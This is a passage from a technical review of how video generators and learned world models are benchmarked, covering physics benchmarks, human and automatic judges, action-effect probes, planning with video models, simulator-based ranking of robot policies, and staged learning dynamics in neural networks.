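The researchers then tested six newer models with both versions of the benchmark. The two versions ranked 4 of the 15 pairs of models differently. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. The new formula alone didn't change the order, so the prompts and the cleaner recordings must have changed it. Removing the irrelevant motion lowered the score of Wan 2.2 most, which suggests that part of its lead came from something other than physics.

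The results for Sora 2, OpenAI's successor to Sora, show how much a score can depend on the prompt and the date.

| Sora 2 | Prompts | Original benchmark | Revised recordings and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, one run | Original | 42.8 | 40.6 |
| April 2026, average of four runs | Original | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| April 2026, average of four runs | Improved | 25.3 | 26.5 |

Sora 2's score on the original benchmark fell by 70% between October and April with the same prompts. Sora 2 is a closed commercial system, so outsiders can't see what changed. Better prompts then doubled the April score, partly because they stopped unwanted camera movement. Since this gain came from the model following instructions better, it isn't evidence that the model had learned any physics.

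Even with clean recordings and clear prompts, a video that shows a physically possible outcome can score badly because the benchmark compares it with only one filmed outcome. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The Morpheus benchmark avoids it by checking whether the motion in a video obeys the relevant equations and conserves quantities such as energy. A program must be able to track the objects' paths, so this method cannot assess splashes or spreading liquids. A path can also obey the equations but be wrong for the scene, for example if a ball starts at the wrong speed.

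### Laws or remembered cases?

The dominoes and the duck are a good test only if the model hasn't seen something similar in training, and outsiders rarely know what commercial models were trained on. Bingyi Kang and colleagues avoided this problem in *How far is video generation from world model* (2024) by using simulated scenes. According to *AxE*, they tested cases within the range of the training data, new combinations of familiar features, and cases outside that range.

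Suppose a model's training videos show red balls rolling at 1–2 metres per second and blue balls at 3–4. A red ball at 1.5 metres per second is within the training range, a red ball at 3.5 is a new combination, and a ball of either colour at 6 is outside the range. A model that has learned that a ball keeps its speed when nothing slows it down will predict all three correctly. A model that copies the closest training case will do well on the first, but may turn the fast red ball blue and slow down the ball moving at 6.

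Motamed and colleagues cite Kang's study both as evidence that video models can learn specific physical laws from enough data and in support of the sceptics' view that a model can produce realistic videos just by reproducing common patterns. Both could be true of the same model if it follows a law within the range of its training data but not beyond. In their own early trials, Motamed and colleagues gave Lumiere a video of balls on a red pool table, and the model immediately turned the table green, the usual colour.

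The 2026 Physics-IQ scores don't show whether newer models still do this, because each score is a single total that combines scenes that resemble the training data with scenes that don't. Testing for this requires access to the training data or a model trained for the purpose.

### Human and automatic judges

For most scenes there is no matching recording, so a person or another model has to judge the video. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, use 350 test items from seven areas, including driving, robotics and human activities. Each item consists of a starting image and a description of an action. A video can earn up to ten points:

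- up to three for following the instruction
- one for each of five physical requirements: nothing moves without a force, changes shape irregularly, passes through something else or floats, and liquids flow naturally
- one for the quality of the frames and one for smooth motion

Suppose the instruction is for a car to turn left, but the car in the video turns right. The video gets one point out of three for following the instruction, because the car moves. If nothing else is wrong, the total is eight out of ten. On a literal reading of the rules, a video in which nothing moves would get seven, because a still picture breaks no physical law and doesn't flicker. Six of the 14 models in the study averaged less than seven.

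The averages ranged from 5.83 for a version of OpenSora to 8.82 for KLING. For every model, 92–99% of the videos met the requirement on liquids. Among the five physical requirements, the models differed most on whether objects kept their shape, with pass rates from 25% to 88%, so the physics part of the total depends heavily on that requirement. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

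These scores come from 65 people, who gave 8,336 complete ratings, or 1.7 per video on average. When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons between two videos, the ratings gave the same winner 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Total scores agreed to within two points in 87.1% of cases, but the best and worst models' averages are only three points apart. A single rating is therefore a poor guide to a video's quality, but a model's average is more reliable because random disagreements partly cancel out over hundreds of videos.

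Li and colleagues used the ratings to train an automatic judge with two billion parameters. They report that its accuracy in predicting the human verdicts was 8.6% higher than that of GPT-4o, a much more general model. However, they trained the judge on 12 of the videos generated for each test item and tested it on the rest, so it had already seen every item and probably many videos from every model. It could be less accurate on videos from newer models, which may contain subtler mistakes.

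An automatic judge can also be right for the wrong reasons. Gemini 1.5 Pro often identified the generated video in the realism test, but Motamed and colleagues found that its explanations were frequently unrelated to what the video showed. A judge that relies on some visual trace of video generation would fail on videos from a new generator that doesn't leave that trace.

The risk grows when developers train a model to raise the judge's scores. Li and colleagues trained a video generator this way and report that its videos improved. But such training also rewards any mistake the judge doesn't detect, so only new human ratings can confirm an improvement.

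Narrower questions may help, because it is easier to check whether the dominoes behind a duck are still standing than whether a video looks physically plausible. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) contains 436 cases, each with five to seven questions about the generated video and their correct answers. The judge can still be wrong about what the video shows, so testers need to compare a sample of its answers with people's whenever a new kind of model appears.

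### Learning an unfamiliar world

Video benchmarks test what a model learned before the test. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an agent can learn a world it has never seen.

The WorldTest procedure has two phases. First, the agent explores without a goal or a reward, and can reset the world to its starting position as often as it likes. It knows what kind of test will follow, but not the details. When the agent decides it is ready, the testers put it in a changed version of the world and give it a goal. The score depends only on what the agent does there, so the testers don't need to know how it represents the world and can give the same test to people and to any kind of program.

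AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small worlds made of coloured squares, most of them on a 16 × 16 grid. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things like growing plants. Chance affects what happens in 17 of the 43 worlds. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Masked frames | Watch a sequence with some parts hidden and choose the missing part of the last frame from six options | 1 if right, otherwise 0 |
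| Change detection | Act in the world while one of its rules changes, and identify the first moment at which the change has an effect | 1 for the right moment, part of a point for a later one, 0 for an earlier one |
| Planning | Bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without resets | 1 if successful, otherwise 0 |

Change detection is the most direct test of whether the agent's model matches the original world, because the agent can tell that a rule has changed only if it has some expectation of what would have happened under the old rule.

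Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. They report that people did better than all five models on all three kinds of test. People's scores were close to the maximum, while the models often failed.

The published gap between humans and models exaggerates the difference between a model and a typical participant, though we can't tell from it by how much. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score for that problem is the 80th percentile of their results. The researchers chose this measure because some participants made little effort. On a test scored 0 or 1, it gives people full marks if about five of the twenty succeed. Each model had only one attempt per problem. Suppose that every person and the model had a 40% chance of solving each problem. At least five of the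 twenty people would succeed on about 95% of problems, so the human score would be around 0.95, while the model would score 0.40.

The records of how people and models explored don't depend on this choice of percentile in the same way. Resets and deliberately doing nothing each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would when checking whether the same actions have the same effect. The models did this much less.

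In the masked-frame test, the models also sometimes identified a contradiction between what they saw and a rule they had inferred earlier, but still based their answer on the old rule. Warrier and colleagues think that poor experiments and a failure to revise earlier conclusions explain much of the gap. They note that they haven't shown that resets cause better learning. Testing this would require making models use more resets or preventing people from using them.

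Results from 2025 are a poor guide to current models, as scores on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, show. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a benchmark in which a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

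Current models would therefore probably do much better on AutumnBench too, but it and ARC-AGI-3 measure somewhat different things. An agent can win a game while knowing only the rules that matter for winning. AutumnBench also tests whether the agent can fill in what it can't see and notice when a rule has changed. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a result can depend partly on the software around a model, such as how that software stores what has happened so far.

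### What 160 benchmarks leave out

Many developers want better world models so that robots can act better. Jena and colleagues looked for benchmarks that could show whether better world models have this effect. They catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots, other agents and world models, published between 2017 and 2026. In 113 of them, testers score how well an agent does its task in an environment. Another 43 score predictions or generated videos that nobody acts on. Only four (WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena) turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result.

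The survey also counted benchmarks that compare two ways of controlling a robot. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The alternative is to predict what different movements would lead to and then choose among them. Of the 160 benchmarks, 138 don't compare the two, 11 compare them partially and 11 compare them explicitly.

Even the count of 11 may be too high. Under the survey's definition, an explicit comparison must run both kinds of controller on the same tasks. But its examples of explicit comparisons include CoPhy, from 2019, which involves no robot controller and tests whether a model can predict how a scene would have turned out if something had been different. Several other examples date from 2020 to 2022, before vision-language-action models became common. The survey also classifies LIBERO-Mem as an explicit comparison in one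 table and a partial one in another.

These counts show that a high score on most world-model benchmarks is no evidence that a robot would act better with the model, because no robot ever used it. High scores on most robot benchmarks aren't evidence of this either, because the system may have succeeded for reasons other than its predictions. Prediction could still be useful for robots. The survey also leaves out papers that introduce a model without a benchmark. Some of those may compare the two approaches, but their authors choose the tasks and the competing systems themselves.

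To answer the question, a benchmark would have to give both kinds of controller the same tasks and report the difference separately for each ability. None of the four benchmarks that turn predictions into actions does this. Prediction should help most when a robot has to remember a hidden object or plan many steps ahead, and least when it can react to what it sees. An average over all tasks could therefore hide a large benefit on those that need memory or planning.

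## Are the predictions good enough to act on?

To be useful for planning, a world model has to correctly predict how outcomes differ between actions. A model can predict the results of recorded actions very accurately and still get these differences wrong.

Suppose a current carries a boat by an amount that varies with a standard deviation of 10 metres, while the boat's motor pushes it half a metre to the left or right. A model that knows the current exactly but ignores the motor explains 99.75% of the variation in the boat's position. It is useless for steering, because it predicts the same position whichever way the motor pushes. A second model misjudges the current by 3 metres but adds the correct half metre for the motor. Its forecasts are much less accurate, but it always correctly predicts the one-metre difference between steering left and steering right.

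### The effect of an action

The effect of an action is the difference between two runs from the same starting point, one with the action and one with a reference action, such as doing nothing:

effect of a = outcome after a − outcome after the reference action

Everything else must be the same in both runs, including chance events. To ensure this, *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) saves the full state of a simulator, including its random-number generator, and runs it forward twice from that state. With a real robot, a tester can only repeat each action from similar starting points and compare the averages.

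Ordinary recordings contain only one run from each starting point, and they can be misleading about the effects of actions. For example, a thermostat turns on a heater when it is cold outside, so in the recordings the heater is often on while the room gets colder. A model that can't observe the outside temperature may learn that heaters cool rooms. It will predict well while the thermostat controls the heater, but a planner using it to warm the room would turn the heater off.

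Resani and Shi trained models directly on the difference between paired runs, and trained a comparison model on the same runs as separate examples. Training on differences reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% in the latent state and by 13.5% in physical quantities. Because the data were the same, the improvement came from the training objective. Models trained on differences from the start predicted ordinary outcomes less accurately, but fine-tuning an existing model on differences avoided this loss of accuracy.

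*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the extreme case, a model that predicts plausible futures but hardly distinguishes between actions. In a maze of identical-looking corridors, turning left and turning right produce almost the same images for a while, though they lead to different places. Training a model to predict images therefore does little to make it distinguish the two futures.

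One study measured how well the distance between two predicted futures indicates whether the real outcomes differ. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task with partly hidden objects, five conventional types of model scored 0.61–0.71, and planning with them succeeded in 47.8–65.1% of episodes. Across these five types, the correlation between score and success was 0.94 or higher on each task. The types also differed in other ways, such as whether they had learned to predict rewards, so the correlation doesn't prove that separating the futures better caused the success. A sixth type, trained to separate futures with different outcomes, scored 0.84 and succeeded in 74.6% of episodes.

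### Reward error and transition error

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tests whether models' predicted outcomes change with the action as the real outcomes do. Most of the tests use Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for speed.

The first experiment compared five published versions of TD-MPC2, each a different size. TD-MPC2 is a planning system that learns to predict rewards and its own latent states. Vakalis used a linear probe to read quantities such as the runner's speed from each model's predicted latent states, then compared the readings with what happened after the same actions to get the transition error.

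Versions with a larger transition error tended to have a lower return, the total reward an agent collects in an episode (rank correlation −0.90). The error in predicted rewards stayed between 0.03 and 0.09 for all five versions. The largest version, with 317 million parameters, had one of the lowest reward errors but the highest transition error. Its return collapsed, which a developer who checked only the reward predictions would not have expected.

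With five versions, a rank correlation of −0.90 means sorting them by transition error gives the reverse of sorting them by return, except that two neighbours are swapped. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in the same direction would occur in 5 of the 120 possible orderings. All five versions also come from the same training recipe, so Vakalis treats the result as a warning sign, not a rule for choosing between models.

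### Three gates

A large transition error can have two causes. The latent state may not contain the quantity at all, or it may contain the quantity but the model may change it wrongly. To separate them, Vakalis devised a test with three gates:

1. A probe must be able to read the quantity from latent states that the model computes from real observations.
2. The probe must also detect the change that an action really causes, when it reads latent states computed from the real outcomes.
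3. The change in the model's imagined outcomes must agree with the real change.

If a model fails either of the first two tests, the third is inconclusive because the tester can't measure the model's predictions.

On Cheetah, the quantity was the speed of the runner's torso five steps after different motor pulses. Vakalis used 48 groups of starting situations to set the probes and pass marks, then tested each model on 96 other groups. The models included LeWorldModel, which learns from video without any rewards, and PreJEPA, which predicts the features of an existing image network. In a second task, Finger Spin, a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge. The table gives R² values, which aren't comparable between tasks.

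| Model and task | Current quantity | Real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Cheetah, 3 checkpoints | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah, 5 training runs | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin, 3 training runs | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

All three LeWorldModel checkpoints passed the first two gates on Cheetah but failed the third badly. An R² of −3.36 means the squared error is about 4.4 times that of a forecast that the pulse changes nothing, and an R² of −6.33 means it is about 7.3 times.

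Even on real outcomes, the probe detected only a small part of the change in speed, with an R² of at most 0.20 at the second gate. The probe's weakness can't explain the whole failure, because the squared error was five to nine times larger for imagined outcomes than for real ones. But the probe was trained on latent states of real frames, so part of the extra error may come from misreading imagined states, where the network may encode speed somewhat differently.

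The models responded to the action, and the whole predicted change in the latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine of 0.85–0.89. But the part of the change that encodes speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7–2.6 times too large. A test that compared entire latent states would therefore have made these models look good.

The severe failure didn't recur in PreJEPA, whose five versions shrank the imagined effect towards zero instead of distorting it. On Finger Spin, the failure occurred in one of three LeWorldModel runs that differed only in their random starting point. In every case in the table, the imagined effects were less accurate than the same probe's readings of real outcomes.

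LeWorldModel had done much better in the broader comparison, where its transition error on Cheetah was less than half that of a TD-MPC2 model trained on the same task. Both results can be true because, as with the boat, most of what happens to the runner in five steps follows from how it was already moving. A model can therefore predict the runner's speed fairly well and still be wrong about the small change that a motor pulse makes.

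### When the test gives no verdict

The test often ended before the third gate. Three separately trained TD-MPC2 models failed at one of the first two gates in every condition, so Vakalis couldn't draw conclusions about their imagined effects. LeWorldModel failed at the second gate on another set of starting situations. Of the 32 systems Vakalis considered, only the five PreJEPA runs met every original criterion for inclusion.

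Developers often train several copies of a model and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a prediction is unreliable. Among the PreJEPA copies, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the actual error when a policy (a program that chooses actions) trained for the task chose the actions. With random actions, the correlation was only 0.027. Disagreement therefore gave almost no warning of errors on unfamiliar actions, when a warning would be most useful to a planner.

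The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one quantity in each and a horizon of five steps. Vakalis didn't test whether a model that passes all three gates leads to better plans, or whether choosing models by this test would raise return. Even a model that predicts effects accurately can lead to a bad plan if two actions are so close in value that a tiny error reverses the choice.

### Accuracy in the wrong places

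Developers usually train a world model to predict the next step, then use it to help an agent earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out that good predictions don't guarantee high reward. In their experiments, the likelihood a model gave to the next observation was not always correlated with the performance of an agent using it. A model can be accurate on average but wrong in the few situations that decide whether the agent succeeds, or inaccurate on average but right in those situations.

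Planning makes this worse because it favors plans whose values the model overestimates. Suppose that 100 plans are all worth exactly 0, and that the model's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 2.5 on average, even though the plan is worth 0. The average gap between estimated and actual value grows as the planner compares more plans.

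In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe that a learning agent may seek out the small share of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Conversely, an agent with a poor model can act in ways that never expose the model's errors. Zhou and Zhang measured the first, harmful case in a simulated kitchen, where 18.4–31.5% of planning failures with the five conventional types of model came from plans with a high predicted value and a low real one.

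Lambert and colleagues proposed giving some training examples more weight than others. Eysenbach and colleagues instead trained the model and the agent together on a single objective, a lower bound on the agent's expected return. By 2023, there were several families of such methods, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

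### Being right only about value

If accuracy in irrelevant places is wasted, a developer could train the model only on what matters for reward. Grimm and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition uses the Bellman update, the basic calculation by which many agents estimate how good a state is:

updated value of s = average of [ r + γ × v(s′) ]

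Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v(s′) is the current estimate of its value, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. The average covers the actions a policy would choose and the next states that may follow. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function v in a given set.

Suppose a robot can turn left, which takes it to the kitchen 80% of the time, or right, which takes it to the office 50% of the time. Otherwise it reaches a dead end. Both rooms have a charger. The robot's model swaps the two rooms, so that left leads to the office and right to the kitchen, but it has the correct chance of a dead end for each turn.

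| Goal | Turn | True chance of success | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger | left | 80% | 80% |
| Reach a charger | right | 50% | 50% |
| Fetch a cup from the kitchen | left | 80% | 0% |
| Fetch a cup from the kitchen | right | 0% | 50% |

This model is as good as a perfect one when the goal is charging. It mispredicts every room the robot could reach but gets the value of each turn exactly right, so the robot correctly turns left. When the goal changes to fetching a cup, the robot turns right and never finds it.

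The definition allows for this because it depends on the chosen set of value functions. Suppose the set contains a function for each room that is 1 in that room and 0 everywhere else, and the policies include both turns. The updates then show the chance of reaching each room, so the swapped model fails. Value equivalence is therefore enough when the goals are known in advance and varied enough to cover later uses. If the developers include fewer goals, the model may get more of the environment wrong.

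There can be good reasons to accept this risk. A network of limited size can't model everything, and Grimm and colleagues argue that leaving things out can save memory and computation without making plans worse. They also argue that the principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that conventional training may lead a model to use capacity on parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

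The TD-MPC2 results don't refute the principle, because the accuracy of Bellman updates depends on which states the model predicts as well as on the rewards. But Vakalis also ranked the five versions by how far they violated the Bellman equation. This ranking correlated at only 0.30 with the ranking by transition error, so it must have followed return less closely than transition error did. In this small sample, quantities that the value-based measure left out were a better guide to how well the planner performed.

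### Planning with video models

The most direct test is to let an agent act on a model's predictions. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a range of image and video generators, in simulated homes and with a simulated robot arm. Of the 160 benchmarks in the survey, it is one of the four that turn predictions into actions and score the result.

At each decision, one program proposes several action plans. The world model generates a video or images of what each plan would lead to, and another program scores these predicted outcomes and picks the best plan. The agent carries out all or part of that plan, receives a new observation and starts again. This is a closed loop, because each new round of predictions takes into account what actually happened after the last action.

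The benchmark has 551 episodes in which the agent has to recognise an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle, and 144 in which it has to find the place shown in a photograph. It also has 184 questions that the agent must explore a building to answer, and four robot-arm tasks with 50 episodes each. The table shows results for the main agent, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters. The last two columns are for the best openly available generator, before and after training on recordings of actions and their effects.

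| Task | No world model | Best generator, unadapted | Best generator, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, success | 50.3% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Finding a place, success | 35.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions, score | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Robot arm, success | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Predictions helped most where the agent only had to move its viewpoint. On the robot arm, the gain of two percentage points amounts to four episodes in 200, which chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues think contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view.

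On the robot arm, a weaker policy that succeeded in 24% of episodes by itself succeeded in 44.7% with an adapted generator. Some of that gain may have come from the added scoring step, since a good scorer can reject bad plans even when the predicted videos are poor.

This is a general difficulty with closed-loop results. Chu and colleagues note that success also depends on exploration, reward design, and the search for plans, so a failure doesn't always come from wrong predictions. Comparing generators within the same system is more informative because the proposing and scoring programs stay the same.

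In such comparisons on the recognition task, the attractiveness of the images was a poor guide to success. It was more useful to check how closely the predicted images matched the real ones after the same actions. Zhang and colleagues call this match controllability, but it measures prediction accuracy. To measure control separately, a tester would also have to compare the predicted difference between two actions' results with the real difference.

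Training the generator Wan2.1 on 80,000 examples of recorded actions instead of 400 also raised success, from 60.3% to 63.3%. With another generator, letting the agent use an average of 11 predictions per episode instead of 3 raised success from 53.4% to 61.0%. Comparing more plans gives a planner more errors to exploit, but in this range the benefit of considering more options was evidently larger.

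### Ranking robot policies in a learned simulator

A developer may have several versions of a robot's policy and want to know which is best. Trying each one hundreds of times on real robots is slow and can be dangerous. The developer can instead run each policy in a world model, which generates the camera images the robot would see after each movement, and count how often the policy succeeds in the generated videos.

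*GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures the quality of such a simulator by the correlation between the predicted and real success rates of different policies. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), researchers use the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the policies lie on a rising straight line when real success is plotted against predicted success, together with the mean maximum rank violation. To calculate the second measure, the tester compares each policy with the others and finds the pairs that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. The tester records the largest gap in real success among that policy's misranked pairs, then averages these gaps over all policies. A score of 0 means the simulator ranks the policies perfectly.

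Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 60% and 20% of real trials, and the simulator predicts 50%, 55% and 5%. The Pearson correlation is 0.96, although every prediction is too low and the second policy is wrongly predicted to be the best. The rank violation is 0.10 for each of the first two policies and 0 for the third, or 0.067 on average. A high correlation can therefore come mainly from predicting that a bad policy will do badly, while developers often need to choose between two good ones.

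The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind reports a large test of this kind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a video generator, to predict what a robot's four cameras would show given its planned movements. They compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including those in later experiments.

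The team reports a strong linear correlation and an accurate ranking of the eight versions, but the predicted success rates were too low. They also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, distracting toys or a coloured cloth to the scenes, then recreated them with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm and a new object to handle the most. The correlation was 0.86 and the rank violation 0.06. If this correlation covers just the four kinds of change, it is weak evidence by itself, because four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about 14% of the time.

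The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. It also closed a laptop, as instructed, with scissors still on the keyboard. The team reproduced both failures with real props. A simulator can be useful for finding dangerous behaviour even if its success rates are wrong, because people can check each suspected failure separately. But these checks don't show how many dangerous actions the simulator missed.

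Other studies found errors in the opposite direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks, and both world models it tested made the tasks too easy. It used only five real runs for each policy and task, so its real results are imprecise. *PlayWorld* (2026) used 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy and found a correlation of 0.877 between the real and simulated results. With 20 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The policies also varied widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be with similar policies.

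A common reason predicted success rates are too high is that the generated video shows a success that wouldn't have happened, such as an object rising with the gripper after a missed grasp. *DreamTrue* (2026) examined this error in 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. For a conventional model, the best-fitting line gave a predicted success rate of 8.7% for a policy that always fails. Training the model further on the results of alternative actions reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, and the rank correlation reached 0.937. However, *DreamTrue* compared the predictions with a physics simulator, and the models only replayed recorded actions, so the policies never had to react to the generated images.

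*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the smallest error, with predicted success rates an average of 2.41 points from those of real robots. Its only ranking mistake was predicting a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

Some simulators underestimate real success rates and others overestimate them, so no general correction turns predicted rates into real ones. A developer has to measure the error with real trials, and the error may be different for other policies. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for a new policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or benefits from a fault in the generated video.

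Using the simulator to train policies increases this risk. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies and still be unsafe for optimizing them. When a developer compares a few finished policies, none of them has adapted to the simulator's mistakes. But training inside the simulator rewards any behaviour that scores well there, including a missed grasp that the video shows as a success.

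## How does the match change during training?

Most of the results so far describe a network at one point in its training, usually the end. Running the same test on a series of checkpoints shows when the match appears, whether it keeps improving and how closely it follows the loss. Developers also need this to choose a checkpoint, because the one with the lowest loss may not be the best for planning.

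### The same test on every checkpoint

The tester uses the same histories, probability threshold and scoring rule for every checkpoint, so that only the network changes between measurements. The checkpoints should include one saved before training began, for comparison.

The tester has to retrain probes for each checkpoint because training changes the activations. A probe fitted to the final checkpoint may misread an earlier one that holds the same information in another form. But a retrained probe can amplify a very faint signal, and so find a quantity long before that quantity noticeably affects the output. To learn when the network starts to use the quantity, the tester has to repeat an internal intervention at each checkpoint.

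Accidentally mixing checkpoints can produce a false result. Han and Qu (2026), in *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*, studied a model that stores a latent state for every sequence during training but has to rebuild these states from observations when used. The stored and rebuilt states seemed to differ substantially, but the stored states came from the last checkpoint and the rebuilt ones came from the checkpoint with the best validation score, which the training program had reloaded automatically.

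When Han and Qu used the last checkpoint for both, the average distance between the two distributions of states fell by 90–91%. The error for individual states fell less, from 0.36 to 0.14 in one run and from 0.43 to 0.16 in the other, so the choice of checkpoint explained only part of the mismatch. The study covers only these two runs, on one simple simulated system.

The tester can then plot the test scores next to the loss on held-out data. The two curves may look very different. On the row of 1,000 positions, knowing where the agent is lowers the average log loss by only about 0.0005. A network could therefore learn to track the position perfectly, raising its distinction recall from 0 to 1, while its loss curve looked flat.

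### Why broad distinctions can come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why a network may learn broad distinctions before fine ones. The paper analyses a deep linear network, in this case one with two layers of weights and no non-linear step between them. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. A single layer could compute anything these two can, but it would learn differently.

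Each distinction in the data, such as animals versus plants, has a strength s, which measures how much of the link between items and properties it explains. (Mathematically, s is a singular value of the table of correlations between them.) The network has its own strength a for the same distinction, which is the product of one weight in each layer. If the two weights start out small and equal, a changes at the rate

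da/dt = 2a(s − a) / τ

where t is training time and τ is a constant that sets the pace. The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a appears because each layer's learning signal is proportional to the weight in the other layer, so neither weight can grow quickly while both are tiny. The result is an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau.

Solving the equation gives the time that a takes to rise from a small starting value ε to within ε of s:

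t ≈ (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so doubling the strength of a distinction nearly halves the time it takes to learn.

Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, as in an example that Saxe and colleagues use. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. With a starting strength of 0.001, the formulas give these times:

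| What the network has to learn | Strength s | Half learned | Almost fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.5τ | 3.0τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ | 4.3τ |
| Canary versus salmon, or oak versus rose | 1.00 | 3.5τ | 6.9τ |

When the network has half learned to tell animals from plants, its strength for telling the canary from the salmon is only 7% of the final value. In a network with one layer, each strength would grow at a rate of (s − b)/τ, where b is its current value. Every distinction would then be half learned 0.69τ after starting from zero, whatever the value of s, so the stages come from having more than one layer.

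In this theory, a distinction is strong if it explains a lot of the training data, regardless of how much it matters for using the model. For example, full columns are so rare in cumulative Connect Four that a network would probably learn about them late, even though they determine which moves are legal.

### Stages in larger networks

Deep linear networks are much simpler than the networks people use. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes a test of a similar theory on a two-layer non-linear network that had to learn several skills. After fitting the theory to the first skill, the researchers could predict the S-shaped learning curves of the others, with frequent skills learned before rare ones.

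According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), such plateaus and sharp drops in the loss appear when training starts from small weights. Formal results cover linear networks and two-layer networks on particular data, but nobody has proved that deeper networks learn this way throughout training. The training method also affects what a network learns first. In a theoretical analysis, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that transformers trained with a method called SAM learn the different directions in the data more evenly than those trained with ordinary gradient descent.

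In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) looked for stages in how a transformer with about two million parameters learned Alchemy, a set of puzzles whose hidden structure is a cube. Each corner of the cube is a stone with its own colour, size, roundness and reward, and a potion turns a stone into the one at a neighbouring corner. The stones and the effects of the potions change from puzzle to puzzle, so the transformer has to work them out from examples in its input.

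In the main experiment, the examples left out the two potions that work along one direction of the cube. This split the cube into two unconnected halves with four stones each. The network had to predict what one of the missing potions would do, and the answer was always a stone in the other half. The researchers split its accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = P(stone is in the puzzle) × P(correct half, if in the puzzle) × P(exact stone, if in the correct half)

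The network first learned to choose one of the puzzle's eight stones instead of any of the 108 possible ones, between about epochs 20 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Random guessing among the eight gives factors of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which multiply to an accuracy of 12.5%. The network did not always learn broader distinctions first, though. The factor for the exact stone rose from about epoch 100 to epoch 240, before the factor for the correct half reached its maximum around epoch 320.

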